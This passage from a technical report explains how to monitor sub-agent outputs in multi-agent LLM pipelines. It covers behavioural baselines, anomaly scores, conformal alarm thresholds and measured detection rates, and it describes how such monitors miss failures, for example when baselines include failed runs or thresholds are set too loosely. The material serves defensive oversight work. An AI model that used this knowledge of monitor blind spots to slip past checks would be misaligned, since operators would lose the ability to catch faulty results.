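A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record activations without extra model calls, but one that uses a closed model through a provider's interface normally receives only text. Naagarajan and Streif could not say what the abnormal activations represent, so a reviewer gets a high score with no explanation for it.

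### AgentFixer's fifteen checks

AgentFixer is a useful catalogue of checks because Mulian and colleagues based them on failures reported in published research and found in CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system. In the table, "system prompt" means the standing instructions that an agent receives with every task.

| What the check examines | What it looks for | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Input against system prompt (3 checks) | Wrong schema; ignored instructions; wrong format | Language model |
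| System prompt alone (4) | Contradictions; examples that don't fit the task; missing edge cases; too narrow a range of examples | Language model |
| Output against system prompt (3) | Wrong schema; ignored instructions; wrong format | Language model |
| Characters in the output (2) | Unusual characters; excessive repetition | Rules |
| Python code in the output (1) | Syntax errors | Rules |
| Output against input (1) | Facts cut short, altered or invented | Rules |
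| Reasoning against action (1) | An action that doesn't follow from the stated reasoning | Language model |

None of the fifteen checks in *AgentFixer* uses past runs. Each compares a model call with its own prompt and input, so they are meant to work as fixed rules. But a language model decides the result of eleven, and its judgement may be wrong. The detailed descriptions mark the other four as rule-based, although the introduction counts three.

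The four checks on the system prompt are the least useful at a handoff because, as long as the prompt stays the same, they should give the same result for good and bad runs, so they belong before deployment. The three input checks can help with diagnosis because they may show that the sub-agent received bad input.

Mulian and colleagues applied the checks to about 1,900 model calls that CUGA made on 24 tasks from AppWorld, a public benchmark. They report "detection rates" of 64% to 88%, which are apparently the share of all calls that the checks flagged, not the share of bad calls that they caught. They also say that many of the flagged problems caused no failure, because language models often adapt to small deviations. At these rates, a validator that held every flagged result would stop most of the work.

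They deal with this by sorting flags into critical, moderate and minor. Another way is to record in the baseline how many flags each agent normally triggers. In CUGA, the API Planner agent triggered many flags in most categories, while Task Decomposition triggered few on its input and output. A format flag on Task Decomposition is therefore more informative than the same flag on API Planner.

### Defining a task class

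Whether any of these measurements is unusual depends on the task. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives the example of a record showing that an agent opened a file. Judging whether the agent had a reason to open it requires knowing its assignment.

A company should define its task classes by what it knows before the run starts, such as the file type, language, page count and supplier. If it defines them by what the sub-agent did, a failed run can land in a class where it looks normal. For example, if the company sorts runs by the number of pages opened and the sub-agent reads only the first page of a five-page invoice, the validator compares that run with runs on one-page invoices and finds nothing wrong.

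Classes that are too broad cause two problems at once. In an invented example, a baseline contains 900 trusted runs on digital invoices and 100 on scanned foreign invoices. The digital runs average 6 tool calls with a standard deviation of 1, and the scanned runs average 14 with a standard deviation of 2. All 1,000 runs average 6.8 calls, with a standard deviation of about 2.66. This is larger than in either group because the two averages are so far apart. The scores below are in standard deviations.

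| Run | Tool calls | Score in its own class | Score in the pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital invoice, sub-agent stopped early | 2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Scanned invoice, sub-agent skipped pages | 6 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Scanned invoice, good run | 15 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Scanned invoice, good run | 16 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

With a warning threshold of 3, the pooled baseline passes both bad runs and flags both good ones. The run that skipped pages of a scanned invoice looks nearly average. A digital run with no tool calls would score 2.6 and pass. If the number of calls on scanned invoices follows a bell curve, roughly 40% of good runs on those invoices would trigger a warning.

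Pooling causes further problems when failure looks different in each class. Failed runs were longer on airline tasks and shorter on retail tasks, so Naagarajan and Streif fitted their length baselines to each domain separately. Activations seem less sensitive to the domain. On the larger of their two data sets, a reference from one domain worked almost as well in the other, though they still advise recalibrating for each deployment.

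### The cost of fine division

Dividing tasks into narrower classes increases the total number of runs needed. With 8 sub-agents, 12 task classes and 2 model versions, a company has 8 × 12 × 2 = 192 baselines to fill, which takes 5,760 trusted runs at 30 per baseline. The number each baseline needs depends on the signal and the scoring method. Tasks also rarely spread evenly over the classes, so some baselines fill slowly. If a sub-agent completes 1,000 runs a quarter and 1% of them fall into its rarest class, that class gains ten runs a quarter. Filling its baseline takes nine months, even if every run succeeds and the company confirms each one, and the company may have switched to another model by then.

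A sub-agent that often fails fills its baselines even more slowly. When Naagarajan and Streif ran the model Qwen2.5-7B on airline tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 50 runs, and another 55 runs added only three successes. They estimated that matching the 64 trusted runs in their main data set would take roughly a thousand attempts. This is a problem because a company has the most reason to check the sub-agents that fail most often.

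A company can reduce the number of baselines it needs in several ways. It can use fixed rules, which need no history and can cover every class of task in which they hold. It can adjust a measurement for the size of the task, for example by recording tool calls per page, so that two-page and ten-page invoices can share a baseline. It can also start with a few broad classes and split one when most of its false alarms come from the same kind of task.

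The narrowest possible class is a single task. Mulian and colleagues compared runs of the same task, though to explain failures rather than detect them. They used 13 AppWorld tasks on which at least one of three language models had succeeded and at least one had failed, which gave 26 pairs of a good and a bad run. For each pair, GPT-4o explained the failure once from the bad run alone and once from both runs. The researchers themselves judged the explanation from both runs better in 12 pairs and about as good in the other 14. However, most invoices arrive only once, so a validator will seldom have a good run of the same task for comparison.

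### Choosing trusted runs

The strongest evidence that a run succeeded is a later outcome that did not depend on the sub-agent's own report. Naagarajan and Streif rely on such outcomes. These outcomes can be slow to arrive. If the company confirms invoices against monthly statements, for example, its newest trusted runs are often weeks old.

An agent can reach the correct outcome without working as it normally would. Some tasks in the benchmark require no change to the database. If the agent hands the customer on one of these tasks to a human without doing anything else, the database is still in the right state and the run counts as a success. A baseline built from successful runs then includes some that end the same way many failures do.

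When no later outcome shows whether a result was correct, a reviewer can compare the result with its source. The reviewer should check a random sample of all results. If the company reviews only the flagged results and trusts the rest, every failure that passes the validator enters the baseline and makes similar failures look more normal.

Probe tasks can supply a baseline before the sub-agent does any real work. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (August 2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that generates test requests from an agent's own description of its skills. For an agent that reports current weather, these include questions within that skill ("What's the weather in Paris?"), requests outside it (scheduling a meeting) and near misses (how much snow Boston had last winter). The tools the agent calls for the questions within its skill form the baseline. If the agent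 normally calls a weather service but answers one question about current weather without it, AgentTrust flags the answer, which must have come from the model's training rather than live data.

Because the baseline comes from observed behaviour, it would include any tool the agent used consistently, even one it should not be using. Red Hat therefore has a language model compare each observed tool with the declared skills. The scoring leaves out failed tool calls, on the grounds that they reflect the service's reliability and not the agent's behaviour. That makes sense for an audit of the agent, but a validator at a handoff should include them, since a failed lookup can spoil the result even when the agent is not at fault.

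Probes may never trigger a tool that the agent rarely needs, so the tool's first legitimate use would look abnormal. Red Hat regards this as an open problem for agents with dozens of tools. The weather probes also show which tools the agent calls, but not whether the temperatures it reports are right. A company with a sub-agent for invoices can check for correct answers too, by using old invoices whose totals it has already confirmed.

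### Failures in the baseline and successes left out

Some failures will get into the trusted runs unnoticed. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect by adding up to nine failed runs to a baseline of 21 successful ones. With all nine added, failures made up 30% of the baseline. The AUROC of the activation score barely changed, from 0.842 to 0.849, while that of the text distance fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They say the activation score changed less because its baseline averages single steps, and most steps in a failed run are normal until the agent gives up. The text baseline averages one embedding per run, so each failure adds its whole text to the average.

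The test probably understates the danger, even for activations. AUROC doesn't account for the threshold, which a working validator usually sets from the scores of trusted runs. If nine of 30 trusted runs are failures with high scores, and the validator allows 10% of the 30 to score above the threshold, the threshold will fall among the failures' scores and most similar failures will pass. The test also added failures chosen at random, whereas the failures that a company overlooks are more likely to share a cause, such as taking the subtotal for the total on every invoice from one supplier. A baseline that contains many of these failures records the error as normal.

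Strict confirmation reduces contamination but can leave the baseline unrepresentative. Suppose the sub-agent correctly processes 500 invoices from large suppliers and 500 from small ones. Most large suppliers send statements, so the company confirms 80% of their runs, but it confirms only 10% of the runs for small suppliers. The baseline then contains 400 runs for large suppliers and 50 for small ones, so small suppliers make up only 11% of it despite accounting for half of the correct runs. Their invoices will look unusual only because the paperwork needed to confirm earlier runs was missing. The company can correct this by reviewing more of the small suppliers' invoices by hand or by giving their confirmed runs more weight.

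Sometimes the successful runs can't be used to build a baseline. Naagarajan and Streif had planned to test detection on a second customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, but the successful runs there were too few and too unrepresentative to give a stable baseline.

### What security teams report

Security teams already build baselines for people and software, mainly to detect intruders and misuse rather than wrong results. In November 2026, Abnormal AI, which sells behaviour-based security software, published a survey on how well security teams do this for AI agents. According to IT Brew, 43.6% of the 525 respondents, all cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, found it difficult to define normal agent behaviour. Abnormal AI, which has an obvious commercial interest in the finding, emphasises in its press release that 46% called their organisations "not at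 all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for agents.

The other answers are hard to reconcile with it. Help Net Security reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task, so few gave a rating in between. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities, a category that includes agents, than by people. Yet 76.2% kept baselines for user sign-ins, and only about half kept them for agents. IT Brew reports that 87% described behavioural baselining as mostly or comprehensively in operation. That answer may mainly concern human users, and the respondents who rated themselves ineffective may be the ones without agent baselines, but the published percentages aren't detailed enough to confirm either explanation.

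Patricia Titus, an executive at Abnormal AI, blames poor record-keeping. She told IT Brew that many companies don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them, and she wants each agent's owner to define what is normal for it. In Help Net Security's account, a security chief describes AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine and was very hard to audit. In such cases a team may see the network traffic but can't tell which agent produced it. A validator at a handoff has less of this problem, because the orchestrator assigned the task and can log the sub-agent's name, the model version and the task class before the run begins.

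## Scoring a result and setting the alarm threshold

After identifying which baseline applies to a run, the validator must combine the run's measurements into one anomaly score and compare it with a threshold. Computing the score requires little more than averages and standard deviations from trusted runs. Setting a threshold with a known false-alarm rate requires additional trusted runs, often more than were needed for the score.

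### One score from several measurements

Suppose that trusted runs on one class of invoices average 6 tool calls, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 420 output tokens, with a standard deviation of 60. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes text.) A new run makes 11 calls and writes 700 tokens. The validator first converts each measurement into a standardised deviation, its distance from the average in standard deviations:

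calls: (11 − 6)/1.5 = 3.33

tokens: (700 − 420)/60 = 4.67

It then combines them with the formula that Naagarajan and Streif used for activations, known as the root mean square:

√((3.33² + 4.67²)/2) = √16.44 ≈ 4.06.

With the thresholds from the first invoice example, a warning at 3 and a hold at 4, the validator would hold this result.

Averaging keeps scores comparable between baselines with different numbers of measurements, but it can hide a single large deviation. If the earlier example of four activations had six more measurements, each one standard deviation from its mean, the score would fall from 2.6 to about 1.8. Squaring also removes the direction of a deviation, so a run with 1 call is scored the same as a run with 11. That suits a class in which failed runs may be either longer or shorter than good ones.

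Naagarajan and Streif combine activations, tool errors and text distance into one score. They standardise each signal so that a higher value is more suspicious, then add the three with equal weight. Weights tuned on labelled failures raised the AUROC only from 0.859 to 0.862, so a company without labelled failures loses little by weighting the signals equally.

If the validator scores every step of a run, it also has to combine those scores. Naagarajan and Streif decided in advance to use the highest step score, but this was the best or joint best choice on only 3 of 13 data sets. On arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-32B, the average of the three highest step scores gave an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.809 for the highest score alone. They explain that a wrong calculation disturbs several steps slightly, while giving up shows mainly in one step. The best way to combine the scores therefore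 depends on how the sub-agent tends to fail.

### Measurements that move together

The root mean square treats the extra calls and the extra text as two separate pieces of evidence. But a sub-agent that makes more calls usually writes more as well, so one harmless cause, such as a long invoice, counts twice. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by taking the correlation between the measurements into account. For two standardised deviations *z*₁ and *z*₂ with correlation *ρ*, it is the square root of

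*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²)/(1 − *ρ*²).

The scores in the table are for an assumed correlation of 0.8 in trusted runs. The score based on *D*² is the square root of *D*²/2, which puts both scores on the same scale.

| Run | Calls | Tokens | Root mean square | Mahalanobis, same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run above | 11 | 700 | 4.06 | 3.33 |
| More calls, more text | 9 | 540 | 2.00 | 1.49 |
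| More calls, less text | 9 | 300 | 2.00 | 4.47 |

The original run now gets a warning instead of a hold. The third run now gets a stricter response, because many calls and little text rarely occur together in this class, though neither measurement is unusual alone. A sub-agent that searched repeatedly and found nothing could produce this combination.

Mahalanobis distance needs an estimate of the correlation between every pair of measurements. Ten measurements form 45 pairs, and the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B form about 8.4 million. If the baseline has no more observations than measurements, the ordinary formula cannot be computed. With few runs, it is safer to drop a redundant measurement or replace two with their ratio, such as tokens per call.

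One-class methods learn a boundary around the trusted runs instead of a centre. Support vector data description finds the smallest sphere that contains most of them, and a mathematical transformation called a kernel lets the boundary bend to fit the runs. This helps when a class has two normal patterns, such as short runs on one-page invoices and long runs on ten-page ones, because their average may not match any real run. The method needs enough trusted runs to trace the boundary. Someone also has to choose how tightly it fits and how many trusted runs may fall outside, with few or no known failures to test those choices. Naagarajan and Streif cite both Mahalanobis distance and one-class methods as earlier work, but report no results for either.

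### Borrowing from other classes

A new or rare class may have only a handful of trusted runs, too few for a reliable average. The company can move its estimate towards the average of all classes:

estimated mean = (*n* × class mean + *κ* × overall mean)/(*n* + *κ*).

Here *n* is the number of trusted runs in the class, and *κ* sets how much the estimate borrows from the overall mean, as if the class had *κ* extra runs at that mean. With 5 runs that average 9 calls, an overall mean of 6 and *κ* = 10, the estimate is (45 + 60)/15 = 7. If the class still averages 9 after 100 runs, the estimate rises to about 8.7, and the overall mean has little effect.

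A standard choice for *κ* is the variance between runs within a class divided by the variance between class means. With a standard deviation of 1.5 within each class, *κ* = 10 fits a company whose class means typically differ by only about half a call. A class that averages 9 looks unusual there, and five runs are fair evidence that the difference is real. If class means vary by about 3 calls, *κ* falls to 0.25 and the estimate becomes 8.9.

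Borrowing from the overall mean gives a misleading baseline when the new class needs a different way of working. The scanned foreign invoices in the earlier example averaged 14 calls with a standard deviation of 2, while digital invoices averaged 6. With five scanned runs, an overall mean of 6 and *κ* = 10, the estimated mean is 8.7 calls. A good run with 14 calls then scores 2.7, and a run that skipped pages and made 6 calls scores 1.3, so the bad run looks more normal than the good one. Borrowing from other scanned invoices would be better.

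A standard deviation calculated from only five runs is also imprecise. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the true value may plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated figure. The company can improve the estimate by pooling runs from similar classes, provided it measures each run's deviation from the mean of its own class. Otherwise the differences between classes inflate the estimate.

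### A threshold from past scores

Bell curves give unreliable estimates of how often a good run will score high, because real tool counts rarely follow them. A slow website or a badly scanned page can send a good run well past the usual number of calls. If calls and tokens did follow independent bell curves, a good run would score at least 4.06 about once in 14 million runs, and at least 3.33, the corrected score, about once in 67,000.

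Conformal methods avoid the problem by taking the threshold from the scores of actual good runs, whatever shape their distribution has. The company sets aside *n* trusted runs, called calibration runs, that it did not use to calculate the averages and standard deviations. It scores them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and chooses *α*, the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

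*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, apply this rule to a group of discussing agents, to decide whether a controller's proposal for the next move in the discussion is good enough. They calculate a separate threshold for each round, using only the calibration discussions that lasted that long.

The rule follows from a simple argument about ranks. Put a new good run together with the *n* calibration runs. If all *n* + 1 come from the same process and their order carries no information, the new run is equally likely to have the lowest score, the highest, or any rank between. (Statisticians call such runs exchangeable.) The new score exceeds the *k*-th smallest calibration score only if its rank is *k* + 1 or higher. Of the *n* + 1 possible ranks, *n* + 1 − *k* meet that condition, so without ties

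false-alarm rate = (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1) = 1 − *k*/(*n* + 1).

For this rate to be at most *α*, *k* must be at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), which gives the formula. Ties, which are common when a score depends on whole numbers of calls, can only lower the rate.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same test as a p-value. The validator counts the calibration runs that score at least as high as the new run, adds one and divides by *n* + 1. If 2 of 99 calibration runs score 4.06 or more, the p-value is 3/100, so the validator would flag the run at *α* = 0.05 but pass it at *α* = 0.01. A p-value is easier for a reviewer to interpret than a raw score such as 4.06, and it puts sub-agents with different scores on a common scale.

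The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which can break when there is a change in the model, its tasks or what the agents see. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows the last of these for agents calibrated alone and then deployed to read other agents' answers.

### How many calibration runs

The rule works only if *k* is no larger than *n*, since there is no twentieth score among nineteen. Solving (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) ≤ *n* gives

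*n* ≥ 1/*α* − 1.

A 5% false-alarm rate therefore needs at least 19 calibration runs, and a 1% rate needs at least 99. With fewer runs, the method in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) sets the threshold to infinity. This keeps the guarantee, but the validator never flags anything.

These minimums apply only to setting the threshold. Ranking runs requires fewer trusted runs. When Naagarajan and Streif cut their trusted set from 21 runs to 5, the AUROC of the activation score stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. A company with 30 trusted runs might reasonably use 11 to compute the averages and 19 to set the threshold.

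Scoring the same runs that set the baseline makes the validator look better than it is, because each run has pulled the average towards itself. On 165 runs with 21 successes, Naagarajan and Streif report an AUROC of 0.842 for activations when the successful runs helped to set their own baseline, and 0.781 when they left each successful run out of the baseline used to score it. They also say that a classifier trained on labelled failures did worse than the simple distance, 0.793 against 0.842, but they tested the classifier on runs it had not seen. The comparable score for the distance is 0.781, which is no better than the classifier's.

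Their threshold has a similar weakness. They flag a run if it scores above the 90th percentile of the trusted scores, which for 21 runs is roughly the 19th lowest score. Even with separate calibration runs, a threshold at the 19th score would flag 3/22, or 13.6%, of good runs on average. The conformal rule uses the 20th score, which would flag 9.1% on average.

Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a company has only one. If the runs in that set happen to be unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low for as long as the company uses it. The table gives the chance of drawing such a set at *α* = 0.05, assuming independent runs without tied scores.

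| Calibration runs | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Chance that the company's own rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5% | 13.5% |
| 39 | Second highest | 5% | 8.8% |
| 99 | Fifth highest | 5% | 2.5% |

A company that wants to be 95% sure that its own false-alarm rate is at most 5% can set the threshold at the highest of 59 calibration scores. The chance that all 59 scores fall below the level that 5% of good runs exceed is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Bates and colleagues developed a general version that covers every threshold at once, and found that the stronger guarantee sometimes makes outliers harder to detect.

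Failures among the calibration runs usually have the opposite effect and raise the threshold, as in the earlier example of nine failures among 30 trusted runs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why this tends to make the test too cautious about raising alarms. The false-alarm rate will look excellent while similar failures go undetected.

### One guarantee for each class

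The false-alarm rate can be 5% over all invoices but much higher in one class. The pooled baseline in the earlier example would flag roughly 40% of good runs on scanned invoices and almost none on digital ones. Since only a tenth of the runs are on scanned invoices, its overall rate would be about 4%, within the 5% limit. A company that checked only the overall rate would miss this, and the people handling scanned invoices would soon stop reading the alerts.

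The usual remedy, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to split the calibration runs by group and calculate a threshold for each group. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes the method and its weakness when there are many classes with little data for each. The 192 baselines in the earlier example would need at least 3,648 calibration runs at 5% and 19,008 at 1%, in addition to the runs used to calculate their averages.

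*Class Adaptive Conformal Training* describes a compromise that groups classes with similar score distributions and gives each group one threshold. Classes too small to place in a group use a threshold from all the data. The validator then has a threshold for every class from the start, but the guarantee covers the group, or the whole company, rather than the single class. Even a class threshold doesn't provide a guarantee for a particular invoice. Dou, Lian and Li (2026) note in *Conformal Cascade* that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

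### False alarms over many handoffs

An orchestrator that combines ten results gives the validator ten chances to raise a false alarm. If each check flags 5% of good results and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a job whose results are all good is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the checks are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 5%, if the same jobs set off all ten checks, to 50%, if no job sets off more than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that separate guarantees for each step give no guarantee for the whole run.

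The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. If a job has ten checks and at most 5% of jobs may raise a false alarm, each check may flag at most 0.5% of good results. This works however the checks depend on one another, but a 0.5% threshold needs at least 199 calibration runs for every sub-agent and task class. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the same difficult jobs produce high scores at several handoffs.

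Measuring that overlap can recover some of the loss. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tried this on a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Counting how often the whole chain failed gave a limit 13.7% tighter than Bonferroni's when the sample was large enough, but a worse one when it was too small. A method that used each stage's own guarantee and an estimate of their overlap gained only 0.6% on average, which would hardly justify the extra measurement for most companies.

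When ten sub-agents work in parallel, the orchestrator can wait for all their results and judge the p-values together. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *i* for which the *i*-th value is at most *i* × *α*/10, and flags the *i* results with the lowest values. At *α* = 0.05, it flags a single result only if its p-value is at most 0.5%, but it flags two if both are at most 1%. This limits the average share of false alarms among the flags, and when all ten results are good it raises an alarm in at most 5% of jobs. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit still holds, on average, when the p-values share one set of calibration runs. They also show that some older tests fail in that situation. For example, Fisher's test, which combines many p-values into a single test of the whole batch, gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of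 5% when a large batch has three times as many results as calibration runs.

### One threshold for the worst score

*PASC* (Pipeline-Aware Split Conformal; Kotte, 2026) sets its threshold on whole jobs. Every score in a job is below a common threshold exactly when the highest one is, so the company records only the highest score from each calibration job. If three handoffs score 1.2, 0.8 and 2.9, it records 2.9. The company then applies the ordinary conformal rule to these highest scores. At *α* = 0.05, at most 5% of good jobs will contain any score above the threshold, if new jobs are exchangeable with the calibration jobs.

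This needs only 19 complete jobs, however many handoffs each contains. The company sets the threshold in advance, so the validator can still check each result as it arrives. However, this approach needs every score from the same calibration jobs. Those scores may be unavailable when different suppliers run the sub-agents and record only passes and failures. Li's method is meant for such cases, and Li recommends PASC when all the scores are available.

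Kotte tested PASC on a language-processing pipeline, not on agents. The pipeline finds names in news text, links them to database entries and assigns each a type. Kotte used 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing. Kotte reports the share of sentences in which all three scores stayed within their thresholds. The table instead gives the share in which at least one score did not, which corresponds to the share of jobs a validator would flag.

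| Permitted rate | Separate thresholds | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 34.3% | 11.3% | 23.4% |

PASC did best at a permitted rate of 10% but missed its target at 20%. In a synthetic test with six stages and a permitted rate of 10%, using a separate threshold for each stage flagged about 47% of cases, close to the rate expected if the checks were independent (1 − 0.9⁶). PASC stayed near its target in the same test.

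The results from the real pipeline are weaker evidence than they look. At the 10% setting, the name-finding stage alone flagged 14.0% of sentences, so errors adding up over three stages explain little of the 13.5% flagged with separate thresholds. When Kotte shuffled the calibration and test sentences together and split them again, that stage flagged 9.8%. The original test sentences were evidently harder than the calibration sentences, so the two sets were not quite exchangeable. PASC flagged 3.6%, which is too low to be typical, because it should flag almost exactly 10% when scores are distinct and exchangeable. It flagged the same 3.6% at two different settings, which suggests that many sentences had the same worst score.

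A common threshold is also too loose for the steadier stages, because the stage with the most variable scores largely determines it. Suppose that good invoice runs rarely score above 2, while good runs by a web-search sub-agent in the same jobs sometimes reach 6. The common threshold may then be close to 6, and an invoice run that scores 5 will pass. Converting each score to a p-value before comparing them reduces the problem, but requires separate calibration runs for each sub-agent.

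### False alarms and detection

Conformal thresholds limit false alarms but don't guarantee that bad results will be detected. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the limit holds for nearly any scoring method, so even a useless one can meet it. For example, a validator that ignored the run and scored results at random would meet a 5% limit, but it would flag only 5% of bad results, the same rate as for good ones.

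A low alarm rate doesn't show that a pipeline's results are reliable. In Kotte's tests on unfamiliar text, with thresholds set on news text at 10%, PASC and Bonferroni flagged none of the 500 sentences from Twitter and none of the 500 from Wikipedia, while separate thresholds flagged 35% and 41%. Kotte counts the absence of alarms as robustness. However, the formulas in *PASC* calculate each score from the pipeline's confidence in its own answer, without using the correct answer, so a sentence within the thresholds may have been labelled wrongly at every stage. The reported figures can't rule out that PASC and Bonferroni passed many errors.

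A stricter threshold can miss more failures. When Naagarajan and Streif lowered the permitted false-alarm rate from 10% to 5%, the detection rate of their combined score fell from 63.2% to 57.6%. Dividing that 5% among ten handoffs would allow only 0.5% at each, and they report no detection rate at that level. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare failures are.

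## How well baseline detectors find failed runs

Published results for these detectors range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. Much of the spread comes from how researchers chose their runs, decided which ones had failed and scored the detectors. Naagarajan and Streif ran the test closest to the method described so far, building baselines only from successful runs. Their best detectors ranked failed runs well above successful ones, but when failures are rare, most alerts at their thresholds would be false.

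### Results on customer-service tasks

The main data set in Naagarajan and Streif's benchmark, SILENT-Bench, contains 660 runs. In each, Llama-3.1-8B served an airline or retail customer played by another open model, Qwen2.5-32B. Only 64 runs succeeded, 46 of 200 on airline tasks and 18 of 460 on retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of the baseline they used to score it. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

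| Signal | All runs | 95% interval | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Repeated calls and text | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 | – | – |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Unfamiliar tool order | 0.619 | 0.565–0.670 | – | – |
| Text distance | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
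| Model judge | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

In the tests that Naagarajan and Streif planned in advance, activations detected failed runs clearly better than transcript length and text distance did. Step count also did better than those two measures, but the planned tests did not include it. Activations lead step count by 0.071 overall but by only 0.014 on airline tasks. A company that can't record activations might therefore detect failed airline runs almost as well by counting steps, though it would do much worse on retail tasks.

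Part of the activation signal comes from transcript length. A run's score is that of its most unusual step, and a longer run has more chances to contain a very unusual one. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC of activations fell from 0.787 to 0.679.

The airline and retail results confirm that each domain needs its own baseline. Treating longer runs as more suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456, a little worse than guessing, on retail tasks. Text distance helps somewhat to identify failed runs within each domain, but hardly at all when runs from both domains are ranked together.

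The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read each transcript and answered whether the run had failed. It called 99% of the runs failures, so Naagarajan and Streif ranked the runs by the probability it gave to that answer. The average probability was slightly higher for successful runs (0.955) than for failed ones (0.937). The judge couldn't see the database, and some successful runs end with the same polite transfer to a human as the failures. They tested only one judge with one prompt, but they cite a study on a related benchmark in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65.

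### Failures with fewer signs

Many of the failed runs contain a tool error, which a simple program can find. To test harder cases, Naagarajan and Streif pooled older and newer runs and dropped every run with a tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. On these runs, activations scored 0.624 (interval 0.523 to 0.720), and text distance scored 0.582, with an interval that included 0.5. They treat 0.624 as the fairest figure for failures with no surface sign, and it is not far above guessing.

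In most of the 660 runs the agent stopped early, so the detector may mainly detect giving up. Searching the transcripts for give-up phrases scored only 0.594 on an older set of 165 runs, so the wording alone does not explain the result. In that older set, activations scored 0.902 on 82 failures in which the agent had tried to change the database wrongly and 0.763 on 62 in which it gave up. Both figures are probably too high, because the 21 successful runs used for comparison seem to have helped set the baseline they were measured against.

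A confident wrong answer is a greater risk to an orchestrator than an agent that openly gives up. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Across seven combinations of model and task, activations scored between 0.63 and 0.81. Transcript length scored as high or higher in three of them.

All the agents were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind leading commercial agents. The 70-billion-parameter agent succeeded only 11 times, too few to show whether detection improves with size. Naagarajan and Streif did not test long multi-agent workflows.

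They also found that a baseline stops working when the agent changes. This is hard to avoid for activations, since models differ even in how many numbers they compute at each step. A milder change, making the same model choose its words more randomly, only lowered the AUROC on airline tasks from 0.818 to 0.793, and a new baseline brought it back to 0.814.

### Alerts per 1,000 runs

AUROC does not depend on how often the sub-agent fails, but precision does. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the share of runs that fail, then

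precision = *dπ*/(*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Naagarajan and Streif applied this formula to their combined score (activations, tool errors and text distance), using the detection rate they had measured on the 165 older runs. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, they report a precision of 0.25 when 5% of runs fail and 0.06 when 1% do. Solving the formula for *d* recovers the detection rate behind each figure:

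*d* = precision × *f*(1 − *π*)/(*π*(1 − precision))

5% fail: 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.95/(0.05 × 0.75) ≈ 0.633

1% fail: 0.06 × 0.10 × 0.99/(0.01 × 0.94) ≈ 0.632.

Both agree with the measured 63.2%. The table gives the average numbers per 1,000 runs and adds the stricter setting, where the detection rate was 57.6%.

| Runs that fail | False-alarm rate | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | All alerts | Precision | Bad runs passed |
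|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 31.6 | 95.0 | 126.6 | 25% | 18.4 |
| 1% | 10% | 6.3 | 99.0 | 105.3 | 6% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 5% | 28.8 | 47.5 | 76.3 | 38% | 21.2 |
| 1% | 5% | 5.8 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 10% | 4.2 |

In the experiment, precision at the 10% setting was 97.8%, but 144 of the 165 runs had failed, so the detector had only 21 good runs to flag by mistake. The figures in the table may be slightly optimistic. Because the threshold was set from only 21 trusted scores, it would flag nearer 14% of new good runs, which would lower the precision at a 5% failure rate from 25% to about 20%.

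Even so, a flagged run in the first row is five times as likely to be bad as an average run, and only 2.1% of the runs that pass are bad, compared with 5% of all runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, not to replace the review. A company whose staff can check 50 runs in every 1,000 would check the 50 with the highest scores.

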